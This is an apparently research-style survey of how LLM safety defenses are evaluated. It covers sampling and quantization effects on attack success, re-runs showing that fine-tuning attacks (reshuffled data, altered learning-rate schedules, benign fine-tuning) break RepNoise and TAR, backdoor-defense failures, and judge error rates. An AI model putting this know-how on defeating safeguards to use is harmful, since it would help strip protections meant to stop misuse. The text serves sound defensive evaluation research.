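Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token. Sampled decoding draws the next token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. Most jailbreak evaluations use greedy decoding because it is simple and nearly repeatable, although deployed chatbots usually sample.

The choice of decoding settings seems to matter little on average when each request gets one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings and sampled 49 answers per request in each setting. The single-answer ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer among the 49 rose with temperature.

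An extreme example shows how both can be true. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The ASR is 20%, however many answers the attacker samples. At a high temperature, suppose every request succeeds 20% of the time. With one answer per request, the ASR is still 20%, but with 49 answers, nearly every request succeeds at least once, because the chance of 49 failures in a row is 0.8^49, or about 0.002%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this change in their experiment. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one.

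In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) raised the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 for four attacks on five models. ASR changed by at most 18 points and in no consistent direction, so they conclude that papers need not report this temperature. That advice seems too lenient, because their evaluation set of ten prompts was too small to rule out a moderate effect on a defense, and temperature clearly matters when an attacker can try again.

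Greedy decoding also isn't perfectly repeatable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the outcome for a request flipped between refusal and compliance at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Different hardware and batch sizes can cause tiny numerical differences, and one changed token early in an answer can alter everything after it.

### The length of the answer

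Evaluators often cap the number of tokens a model may generate. These caps range from 150 in JailbreakBench's tests of defenses to 2,048 in some of Qi and colleagues' tests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite the 2024 HarmBench paper's finding that measured ASR falls as the target model generates more tokens, and suggest that judges may make different errors on short and long answers.

A model can also start to comply and then refuse. If the cap cuts off the answer before the refusal, a lenient judge may count it as harmful. A short cap therefore penalizes defenses that interrupt harmful answers partway through. A strict judge may make the opposite error and score a truncated answer as harmless because the harmful details would have come later. Beyer and colleagues recommend generating until the model ends its turn, since users see the full answer. If the original evaluation used a cap, a port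 can isolate the effect of length by generating the full answer once and scoring both the complete text and, for example, the first 150 tokens.

### Quantization

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. A researcher with a small GPU may load a defended model at 4 bits even though its developers tested it at 16. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) sent 300 SORRY-Bench requests to Qwen3-4B. The model complied with 14.7% at 16 bits, 13.3% at 8 bits and 19.0% with one 4-bit method, but 11.0% with another, AWQ. The rise to 19.0% is a difference of 13 requests and could be due to chance. However, with a different judge and 426 requests, the same change from 16 to 4 bits raised compliance by 8 percentage points.

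The smaller Qwen3-1.7B appeared much less safe at 4 bits, with compliance rising from 56.7% to 77.6%. But a simple test for repeated phrases flagged 42% of its answers as incoherent, up from 3% at 16 bits, so some of the apparent harm may come from the judge misclassifying incoherent text.

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), linguists rated Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 1,067 questions. The share of unsafe answers was 7.4% at 16 bits, 7.8% with the 4-bit method QUIK and 13.5% with a 2-bit method. In the paper's automated tests, QUIK was the safest of three 4-bit methods on Llama but the least safe on Mistral-7B. Someone reimplementing a defense therefore needs to know the quantization method as well as the bit width.

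These experiments used ordinary chat models, and a defended model could be more sensitive to rounding. Four bits allow 16 values. If a group of weights ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, neighboring values are about 0.013 apart, and rounding can erase changes smaller than half that distance. Light defense training may change many weights by less than that. Some of the defense could survive, because some weights lie close enough to a rounding boundary that a small change moves them to a different value. Finding out requires testing the defended model at both precisions.

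### Comparing what the two versions send to the model

Comparing printed prompts is not enough, because software often hides special tokens and drops whitespace when it converts tokens back to text. The comparison has to use the token IDs, the numbers that the model actually receives:

1. Choose about ten harmless requests, including a very short one, a long one, one with a line break and one with a system prompt. For an inference-time defense with random changes, fix the seed or save the altered prompts and use them in both versions.
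2. In the original code, save the full list of token IDs immediately before the call to the model. Do the same in the port, with the same tokenizer version. Some templates insert today's date, so set the same date in both.
3. Compare the lists and find the first position where they differ. A difference at the beginning usually means a missing or doubled start token, or another system message. A difference at the end often comes from whitespace or a missing assistant header.
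4. If an attack or defense edits tokens directly, convert the whole conversation to the text a user could send and tokenize it again. The IDs should not change. For an attack that aims at a fixed opening, also compare that opening, token by token, with how the model's answers really begin.
5. Generate greedy answers to the requests one at a time and then in a batch. If they diverge within a few tokens, check the padding before running any attack.
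6. Save the token IDs with the results, along with the temperature, length cap, stop tokens and weight precision.

Researchers porting a defense should first copy the original code's prompt format, even if it is unusual, and test the model developer's template separately. For example, the official evaluation of RepNoise puts each request between the words "Question:" and "Answer:" and uses no chat template, even though the underlying model is Llama-2-7B-Chat. A port that silently added the chat template would not repeat the published test.

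## Rerunning the attack: defenses that failed on re-evaluation

A defense can lose its measured effect even when the defense itself is unchanged. Qi and colleagues tested the original RepNoise and TAR checkpoints, so a simplified loss or a badly tuned reimplementation could not explain any difference in results. They changed only the evaluation, mainly how they ran the fine-tuning attacks, and found that both defenses could fail. They chose these two because both papers clearly specify the intended attackers and what would count as a failure.

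RepNoise's developers had reported that their defended Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They considered only fine-tuning attacks and warned that high learning rates could break the defense. TAR's developers had claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, based on 28 attack settings. The reruns used TAR's second biosecurity checkpoint. Before any attack, it scored near 25% on WMDP-Bio, the level expected from guessing, compared with 71% for the undefended model.

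### Five orders of the same data

The order of training examples in fine-tuning normally depends on a random seed. The RepNoise code used one fixed order and greedy decoding, so its attack had no randomness. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling and ran each attack with five seeds. They kept the checkpoint, code, hyperparameters, data and scoring the same.

The re-evaluation reproduced the published RepNoise results with shuffling off. With shuffling on, the published numbers still fell within the range of the five runs, but at two of the three learning rates, the most successful attack run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

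The re-evaluation of TAR repeated three attacks from the original paper, which had reported that two failed completely and the third raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio to about 45%. The published results fell within the range of the reruns, but in the worst run of each attack, accuracy rose above 60%. For the two attacks reported as failures, TAR's protection therefore dropped from about 46 percentage points in the published run to less than 11 in the worst rerun.

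A programming fault had hidden this variation. TAR's code was meant to shuffle the data, but a library it used could restore the fixed order or replace the chosen seed with a default. Tamirisa and colleagues later confirmed the fault and found that every data order in their test attacks had also occurred in the simulated attacks used for training, an evaluation error that favored the defense in their first results. RepNoise's test had a different weakness. It used one fixed order, which is a legitimate attack but a very narrow sample of what an attacker could do.

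### A standard trainer in place of the authors' own

Qi and colleagues then rebuilt the attacks with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. The rebuilt attack on RepNoise was more successful and more consistent, and the defended model became as vulnerable as the undefended one. The attacks on TAR also generally became more stable and more successful.

An error in the original attack code is probably one reason RepNoise first looked stronger. The code calculated the attacker's loss on every token, including the prompt and the padding, so the attack spent part of its training learning to predict padding. If a harmful answer takes up 50 of 200 positions, for example, only a quarter of the positions averaged into the loss belong to that answer. The rebuilt attack calculated the loss on the answer alone.

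The rebuilt RepNoise evaluation differed from the original in more than its trainer. According to the paper's appendix, it also sampled its answers, while the original used greedy decoding. The main text describes the trainer as the only difference, but the gap between the two codebases could have several causes. Qi and colleagues ran the defended and undefended models through the same code, so their finding that the two were equally vulnerable still stands.

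They also found that 75.3% of RepNoise's test items appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. This overlap could have helped either side. To check, they built a new attack set of 4,986 examples and a test set of 699 questions that shared no items with each other or with the defense's training data. RepNoise still made no significant difference. The errors therefore don't explain the reversal. More likely, the defense is weak even against the attackers its paper describes.

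### Why TAR's protection was fragile

TAR did make some attacks fail. In two of the original attacks, the attacker's loss jumped during the first few training steps because the gradients were extremely large. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model too badly for the attack to recover. When they switched to a learning-rate schedule that avoided the jump, the loss fell smoothly to zero, and the attack restored most of the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy in every run. The modified attack needed no more computation than the original attack of the same length.

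In the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation. When TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the attacked model's general knowledge was also low. They consider this acceptable because they see keeping the model useful as the attacker's problem. But a low score after an attack can then come from a model that barely works, which an attacker would notice and try to avoid. They also offer evidence that TAR works as intended. For about the first 200 steps of one attack, the model spread its predictions almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, which is what TAR's loss rewards. Both explanations could be correct, since a model in that state is also hard to train.

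The original 28 settings didn't include the changed schedule, so this part of the reversal came from the first evaluation's narrow set of attacks. No developer can test every schedule, but Qi and colleagues used the loss curve to decide which one to try.

Two results together suggest that RepNoise and TAR hid harmful abilities instead of erasing them. RepNoise largely lost its effect after fine-tuning on 100 examples that contained no harmful requests. Fine-tuning TAR on text covering knowledge that its training was supposed to preserve restored most of its WMDP-Bio score. That text should contain nothing hazardous, though a language model sorted it and may have let some relevant passages through.

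### The mean over 28 attacks and the worst case

TAR's original paper summarized its biosecurity results as a mean accuracy of 31.3% over all 28 attacks, only about six points above guessing. It also reported that two of the attacks, both using LoRA, broke the defense.

A mean can stay low despite such failures. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 28% and two raise it to 70%. The mean is 31%, close to the published figure, but anyone who uses one of the two successful attacks recovers nearly all the lost accuracy. The mean also depends on how many variants of each attack the developers include. In the TAR paper, 20 of the 28 settings used the same fine-tuning dataset with different hyperparameters. If the two successful attacks in the example were the only ones using LoRA, and the rest used full fine-tuning, giving the two methods equal weight would raise the mean to 49%.

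The mean and the worst case therefore support different claims. The mean estimates the result for someone who picks a setting at random from the list, so it is relevant to accidental damage or a careless attacker if the list resembles what such people do. The worst case is relevant to an attacker who can try several settings and keep the best result. When the weights are downloadable, only time and money limit the number of tries. Since both defenses were meant to stop deliberate misuse, Qi and colleagues argue for emphasizing the worst case. The worst case on a list is still only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, because an attack outside the list may do better.

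### What five seeds can show

The formula for repeated jailbreak attempts also applies to repeated runs with new seeds. An attack that works with 20% of seeds has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, and one that works with 10% of seeds has a 41% chance. Five failures in a row are therefore weak evidence for a defense. At the 95% confidence level, they are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%. Ruling out a success rate above 10% at the same confidence level takes 29 consecutive failures.

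A single success, by contrast, refutes the claim that an attack never works. Taking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates how well the attack works, but that can't explain the TAR result. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, so the standard error of a 60% score is only about 1.4 percentage points, far less than the rise from 25%.

Five runs are too few to show how often the attack works, since one success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 62%. The original paper's number fell within the range of the reruns, but this isn't strong evidence in the paper's favor. If the published run and the five reruns were six random draws from the same distribution, the published result would fall between the highest and lowest of the others two times out of three.

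The seeds also varied only the attack. Every run started from the same checkpoint, so the results don't show how much protection TAR or RepNoise would give if trained again. A researcher who reimplements either defense has to vary the defense's training seed too.

### Replayed and re-optimized attacks

An evaluator replays an attack by preparing it against another model, usually the undefended one, and using it unchanged on the defended model. To re-optimize the attack, the evaluator repeats the search with the defended model as the target. Replaying takes little compute and gives every defense the same test, but it measures only whether old attacks still work. An attacker who can search again can also keep the old attacks, so the replayed attack success rate (ASR) is a lower bound on what that attacker could achieve. The SmoothLLM results from replayed prompts may therefore overstate its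 protection.

The distinction between replayed and adaptive attacks is less clear for fine-tuning attacks, which always calculate their gradients on the defended model and so adapt to it to some extent. But the evaluator can still reuse settings that worked well on an ordinary model, such as the learning rate. TamperBench searches for new settings for each model. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the five-seed runs replayed the original settings, while the runs with a changed schedule adapted the attack to TAR. The five-seed runs count more heavily against the TAR paper's claims because they used attacks that TAR was supposed to withstand.

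An evaluation can also mix the two approaches. To test the version of TAR that refuses harmful requests, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the defended model and then sent it a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The ASR was 63.9%, but an attacker who also rewrote the prompts for the tampered model might have succeeded more often.

Developers often re-optimize attacks themselves while building a defense. Tamirisa and colleagues added some of their test attacks after those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR, and trained later versions against similar ones. For one type of attack, this lowered the recovered accuracy from 58.7% to 29.7%. Developers can therefore repair known weaknesses, but these attacks are no longer an independent test, because the developers kept changing the defense until it withstood most of them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*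 (2026) found that later attacks of other kinds raised the attack success rate against TAR severalfold in some cases, though TAR still resisted them much better than the undefended model did.

### Earlier defenses that failed in the same way

Researchers who study image classifiers have seen such reversals for years. An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier mislabel it. Qi and colleagues recall that many published defenses against such images failed after slight changes to the attack or its code. Some of the original evaluations had therefore used attacks that were too narrow, and others contained errors. In the title of one work that Qi and colleagues cite, Nicholas Carlini states that fixing a single line of code breaks a defense called SABRE.

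Backdoor defenses have a similar history. A backdoored network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a pair of sunglasses in a photo of a face. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, trained nine backdoored image classifiers and tested published defenses on them. The table shows five of the nine. The first three columns of figures give the share of triggered images that fooled the network, and the last gives the share that STRIP, a detector, failed to flag.

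| Trigger | No defense | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-it note | 99.8% | 99.7% | 12.4% | 100% |
| Sunglasses | 100.0% | 96.0% | 38.1% | 10.3% |
| Fixed noise | 100% | 14.7% | 4.8% | 43.5% |
| Pattern that moves each label up by one | 95.9% | 57.4% | Failed | 99.2% |
| Yellow triangle and red square together | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 22.2% |

Fine-pruning removes neurons on the assumption that triggered and ordinary images activate different ones. In the original evaluation, it worked on a network with the sunglasses trigger. Veldanda and Garg trained a network with the same trigger but different hyperparameters, and fine-pruning then had almost no effect because ordinary images activated the backdoor neurons too. The original evaluation had covered too few attack settings, just as the TAR paper had tested too few schedules.

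The other two defenses failed mainly because they rely on narrow assumptions about the backdoor. Neural Cleanse looks for a small, compact trigger. It did well on the Post-it note, which fits that description, and had no effect on the triangle and square. For the sunglasses, the noise and the two shapes, Veldanda and Garg also gave it the attacker's target label, which a real defender wouldn't know. STRIP assumes that every triggered image gets the same wrong label, so it missed nearly all images in the attack where the wrong label depended on the original one. These results show that the defenses protect against fewer attacks than their names suggest, but they don't show a mistake in the original experiments.

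Circuit breakers were never meant to stop fine-tuning attacks. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, Tamirisa and colleagues measured an ASR of 1.4% for the circuit-breaker checkpoint and 14.7% for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the fine-tuning attacks described earlier, the circuit-breaker checkpoint did 12 points worse than the undefended model. The low ASR on jailbreak prompts is consistent with the defense's purpose, but the fine-tuning result shows that this protection does not carry over to attackers who can change the weights.

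TAR's refusal version had the opposite pattern. After fine-tuning, it was the most resistant of the models tested, but before any tampering its ASR was 31.4%, more than twice that of the undefended model. Tamirisa and colleagues did not prioritize the rate before tampering. Which of the two defenses looks better therefore depends on whether the attacker can change the weights.

### What the defenders can still claim

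Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned TAR's training data and retrained the model with the same method and hyperparameters. This produced the second checkpoint, which failed in the reruns described above, so cleaner data alone did not make TAR durable. After the re-evaluation, they also fixed the shuffling and repeated one 1,000-step attack with five data orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in all five runs, then varied between them. The revised paper therefore reports 500-step attacks, each averaged over three seeds. The 35.2% average over 26 attacks given earlier comes from this revision.

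This revised claim is much narrower than resistance to 5,000 steps. The re-evaluation doesn't test it directly, because Qi and colleagues ran their TAR attacks for 1,000 steps and measured accuracy at the end. The revision also averages three seeds, which understates what an attacker gets by keeping the best of three runs, and its mean still includes only two LoRA attacks.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that papers proposing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but in tests by other researchers, the best defenses withstand only several hundred steps. They add that longer-lasting methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. For instance, the second TAR checkpoint solved 4.8% of GSM8K's school math problems, compared with 74.4%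 for the undefended model.

The gap between the two figures in that observation is smaller than it looks because one is in examples and the other is in steps. The RepNoise attack used 10,000 examples in batches of four, or 2,500 steps. TAR's 500 steps used batches of 64 in most settings, or 32,000 examples, counting repeats. TAR's own revision, from 5,000 steps to 500, is a clearer example of the decline because both numbers are in steps.

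A defense that eventually fails may still be useful if it makes an attack require more resources. Tamirisa and colleagues say that TAR increases the resources an attacker needs at the start but that attackers can eventually get around it, so they present it as a supplement to other protections. Qi and colleagues agree that such a limited claim can be worthwhile, and compare it to rating a safe that should withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A rating for a language model would have to specify the permitted kinds of fine-tuning, the number of steps and the number of attempts.

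But the extra cost may be small. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they are unsure how hard it is for attackers to obtain suitable training data. If a run costs $30 and only one in five succeeds against a defense, the attacker can expect to spend about $150.

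## Choosing and instructing the judge

Even if a defense and an attack both match their originals, the measured effect depends on the judge. In one extreme case, a translation attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another. Smaller disagreements between judges are common, and they can shrink or exaggerate the measured difference between a defended and an undefended model, or create one where none exists.

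### Four kinds of judge

A refusal rule only looks for stock refusal phrases. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but it doesn't check whether the answer contains anything harmful.

Guard classifiers such as Llama Guard and WildGuard check for unsafe content in general, not whether the attacker got what they asked for. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that an answer can use toxic language without fulfilling the request, and that a harmful answer can use neutral language.

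A trained completion judge reads both the request and the answer and classifies whether the answer fulfills the request. The best-known one is a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests.

A prompted model is a general-purpose language model given written instructions for judging. In JailbreakBench, the model is instructed to give one overall verdict. JADES, a newer method, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each.

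StrongREJECT exists in two versions. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), its developers describe a set of instructions for a prompted model such as GPT-4o mini, and a trained judge that runs locally. They made the trained judge by fine-tuning Gemma 2B, a small model, on about 15,000 answers that the prompted version had scored. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula for the prompted version:

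score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the code rescales both ratings to a range of 0 to 1. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63.

An average StrongREJECT score is not an ASR. A model that refuses half of the requests and answers the rest perfectly averages 0.5, as does a model that gives every request a mediocre answer scored 0.5. If only scores above 0.5 count as successes, the ASR is 50% for the first model and 0% for the second.

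The score also falls when a model becomes less capable. Hossain and colleagues measured an average of 0.76 for Qwen3-0.6B-Base and 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base after malicious fine-tuning. The two models refused about equally often, but the smaller one's answers were vaguer and less convincing. A defense that damages a model can lower the score in the same way, so evaluators should report the refusal rate separately.

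### How judge errors shrink a measured effect

A judge can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags. If the true ASR is 40%, the judge correctly flags TPR × 40% of all answers and wrongly flags FPR × 60%. In general:

observed ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

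Suppose a defense lowers the true ASR from 40% to 10%. The table shows what two judges would report.

| | True value | TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05 | TPR 0.90, FPR 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ASR | 40% | 41% | 51% |
| Defended ASR | 10% | 14% | 31.5% |
| Effect | 30 pp | 27 pp | 19.5 pp |
| Relative reduction | 75% | 66% | 38% |

Subtracting the defended rate from the undefended one gives a simple rule:

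measured effect = (TPR − FPR) × true effect

The two judges have nearly the same true positive rate, so the gap between their results comes mostly from false positives. False positives affect the defended model's results more because more of its answers are harmless. Depending on which judge it used, a research group would report that the defense stops either two thirds of successful attacks or little more than a third.

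Mu's test of six judges on two sets of human-labeled answers gives an idea of real judges' error rates. One set, JailMeter-Eva, contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals. Human labelers marked 73 as successful attacks. The published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines missed harms and false alarms) are enough to calculate how many errors of each kind a judge made.

| Instructions | TPR | FPR | Measured effect if the true effect is 30 pp |
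|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92% | 4% | 26 pp |
| StrongREJECT | 89% | 6% | 25 pp |
| JailbreakBench | 75% | 12% | 19 pp |

With the JailbreakBench instructions, the judge flagged 85 answers, or 26%, which is close to the true rate of 22%. But it missed 18 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 30 failed ones. A judge can therefore estimate one model's ASR roughly correctly and still understate the difference between two models by a third.

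Mu ran all the prompted judges on the same Qwen model to compare their instructions fairly, so JailbreakBench's judge might do better with its original model. JADES's developers also built the other test set, JailbreakQR, which could favor their method. However, JADES also did best on JailMeter-Eva, which a competing judge's developers built. On JailbreakQR, which includes refusals, accuracy was 92.3% for JADES, 89.5% for the StrongREJECT instructions and 88.3% for HarmBench's trained judge.

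The formula applies to one answer per request. If an evaluator samples many answers and counts a request as successful when the judge flags any of them, false positives accumulate. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge has an FPR of 5%. If the errors are independent, the judge will flag at least one of 50 answers for 92% of requests. Real errors tend to cluster on particular requests, so the inflation is usually smaller, but a judge that is accurate enough for single answers may still produce too many false positives when each request gets 50.

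### When a defense changes the style of answers

The measured effect is proportional to TPR − FPR when the judge has the same error rates on defended and undefended answers. Those rates can differ if the defense changes how the model writes.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested how style affects judges. A language model rewrote each of 100 answers, half of them harmful, as a bullet list, a news report and a story. New human labels matched the original ones for at least 99% of the rewritten answers, but the rewriting did affect the judges, most of all when the answers became stories.

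| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original → story | Harmless answers flagged, original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

Each percentage is based on 50 answers, so the smaller changes amount to one to three answers. The number of harmful answers that the HarmBench judge missed rose from 6 to 18.

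These rates mean that a defense could appear to lower ASR just by changing the style of the model's answers. For example, a defense might leave the true ASR at 40% but make the model answer in a more literary style. With the HarmBench judge's rates for the original answers, the observed ASR is 0.88 × 40% + 0.22 × 60%, or 48%. With its rates for stories, the observed ASR is 0.64 × 40% + 0.14 × 60%, or 34%. The defense would appear to lower ASR by 14 percentage points without preventing any harmful answers. With Llama Guard 3, the same defense would appear to make the model slightly less safe.

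Several defenses change the style of a model's answers. Circuit breakers can make a model produce incoherent text in response to harmful requests. A paraphrasing defense changes the prompt the model receives, and a self-reminder may add warnings to answers that are otherwise harmful. Evaluators therefore need to measure the judge's error rates on answers from the defended model too.

### Two StrongREJECT judges in TamperBench

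In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues used both versions of StrongREJECT to score models after malicious tampering attacks. One version is the instructions, applied by GPT-4o mini, and the other is the trained judge. The table shows the average scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and for two author checkpoints built on it.

| Model | Instructions with GPT-4o mini | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.85 | 0.76 |
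| CRL | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| TAR | At most 0.62 | 0.41 |

GPT-4o mini classified 38% of the attacked TAR model's answers as refusals, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Because a refusal scores 0 and no answer scores more than 1, TAR's average score cannot exceed 0.62. If TAR's other answers were as specific and convincing as the undefended model's, its average would be about 0.59.

CRL had no measured effect with one judge and lowered the score by 0.06 with the other. TAR lowered the score by at least 0.23 with the prompted judge and by 0.35 with the trained one. The choice between two versions of the same judging method therefore determined whether CRL seemed to help, while TAR's effect was large enough to show up with either.

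The trained judge learned from the prompted version's scores, so it is not an independent check. Neither result includes human labels for these answers, which would be needed to decide whether CRL's 0.06 is real. The two judges may also have scored different attacked models, because Hossain and colleagues report the most harmful trial for each attack and don't say whether they used the same trial for both judges.

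A difference in judges can't explain the whole gap between the TAR port and the author checkpoint, because the port averaged 0.79 with the GPT-4o mini judge, at least 0.17 more than the checkpoint with the same judge. Most of the gap probably comes from the training runs.

### Four judges on the same answers

In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a result about a defense holds under a different judge. They studied ECSO, an inference-time defense for models that accept images and text. ECSO prompts the model to check whether its own answer is harmful. If the model flags the answer, ECSO replaces the image with a caption and has the model answer again. The researchers disguised harmful requests as code or formal logic and compared ECSO's results with and without an unrelated image in the prompt.

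With the original judge, attaching the image lowered ASR by at least 20 percentage points in eight of ten combinations of model and attack, and by as much as 73 points in one. The researchers then gave the same stored answers to three more judges from different companies. The image lowered ASR under all four judges. But on the requests disguised as code, the measured ASR differed between judges by a factor of two to four, mainly because some judges counted an unfinished program with no working harmful content as a success and others didn't.

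This result supports trusting the direction of a large effect more than its size. If one judge puts the starting ASR at 80% and another puts it at 20%, even a perfect defense can't lower the second judge's ASR by more than 20 points. The judges may not agree on the direction of smaller effects, since judge errors can reverse a drop of five points much more easily than a drop of 50. The experiment compared two ways of using one defense, so it didn't test whether judges agree on the ranking of different defenses.

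### What "near chance" means in the largest human audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for judges than Mu's study does. Its researchers collected 6,642 human labels for answers to 100 HarmBench requests. The answers came from four models under five attacks, including GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, which makes many random changes to a prompt and keeps the most harmful answer. Labelers rated each answer from 1 to 5, and ratings of 3 ("partial compliance") or higher counted as harmful. Four judges then scored a subset of 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of model and attack.

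The judges were little more accurate than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. Their accuracy also varied with the model and the attack. On answers to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the cutoff did not solve the problem. For Llama-3.1-8B under GCG, a judge called JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 64% of the time. Under GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's feedback to improve its prompts, the figure was 48%, slightly worse than chance.

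The "near chance" result applies only to answers that StrongREJECT's trained judge had already flagged as harmful. The researchers kept only those answers to save labeling effort, which removed nearly all the easy cases. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 900 plain refusals and gets half of 100 borderline answers right. Its accuracy is 95% on the full set and 50% on the borderline answers.

If other judges tend to make the same mistakes as StrongREJECT, they will do especially badly on a set that contains all of its false alarms. Nobody labeled the answers that StrongREJECT judged safe, so the study can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

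Removing easy refusals is only part of the explanation. JailMeter-Eva also contains no refusals, yet the judges in the table above were 85% to 95% accurate on it. Its answers come from a single model and different attacks, and its labels follow a different definition of success. The labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. JailMeter's definition also depends on whether the answer is complete enough. A judge can therefore agree with one group of labelers much more often than with the other.

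The study remains important because a reported ASR is based on flagged answers. The paper counts 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, yet gives the harmful class the larger percentage. It also reports that answers became rarer from rating 1 to rating 5, so the counts are probably right and the percentages swapped. In that case, people considered only about 22% of the flagged answers harmful.

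To correct for false alarms, the researchers multiply the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. In one of their examples, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N generates up to 10,000 answers per request, so it has many chances to trigger a false alarm. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

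This correction has two weaknesses when applied to defenses. The first is that it ignores harmful answers the judge missed. In the earlier example with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.25, the undefended model's observed ASR is 51% and the judge's precision is 71%. Multiplying them gives 36%, but the true ASR is 40%.

Precision also falls as a model becomes safer, because a larger share of the flagged answers are false alarms. In the same example, the defended model's precision is only 29%. Multiplying its measured ASR of 31.5% by the undefended model's precision of 71% would give 22%, more than twice the true ASR of 10%. Evaluators therefore have to measure precision separately for each model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test any defenses, so evaluators can't use its precision figures to correct published defense results.

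Averaging the judges' scores did not help much either, since the averages still did not clearly match human ratings. For some requests, nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that a verdict is correct. Restricting the test to the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, but it may leave out the kinds of harm that are hardest to recognize.

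### Twelve wordings of the same instructions

A prompted judge's verdicts also depend on the exact wording of its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, April 2026) tested 12 versions of a judge prompt with the same definition of harm. The versions varied in whether the judge had to check each claim in the answer separately or give an overall verdict, and in whether the prompt cast the judge as an expert or described only the task. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied all 12 prompts to the same answers, which six models had given to HarmBench's 400 requests without any jailbreak.

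The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the range was only 2.1 points. Most of the variation came from small changes in wording. DeepSeek V3's rate was 20.3% when the judge's system prompt began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness" and 37.5% when the judge was told to "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content", though both prompts asked for an overall verdict and neither mentioned an expert.

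The wording of the judge prompt can change the measured difference between two models even when both are judged with the same wording. DeepSeek V3 had a higher rate than GPT-4.1 with all 12 prompts, but the gap ranged from 10 to 32 points. If these were an undefended and a defended version of the same model, the defense would appear to work with every prompt, but the largest measured effect would be about three times the smallest.

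Rankings were more stable. Zhang compared them using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The mean was 0.89, which means that two prompts ordered about one of the 15 possible pairs of the six models differently, on average. The disagreements mostly involved models with similar rates. GLM-5, for example, looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with some wordings and safer with others. Defenses with similar measured effects could switch ranks in the same way.

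Copyright requests, such as those for the text of a protected work, accounted for most of the variation. Their average rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. HarmBench has 100 copyright requests, a quarter of the benchmark, so they could move the overall rate by about 10 points. All the other categories together could move it by less than 3.

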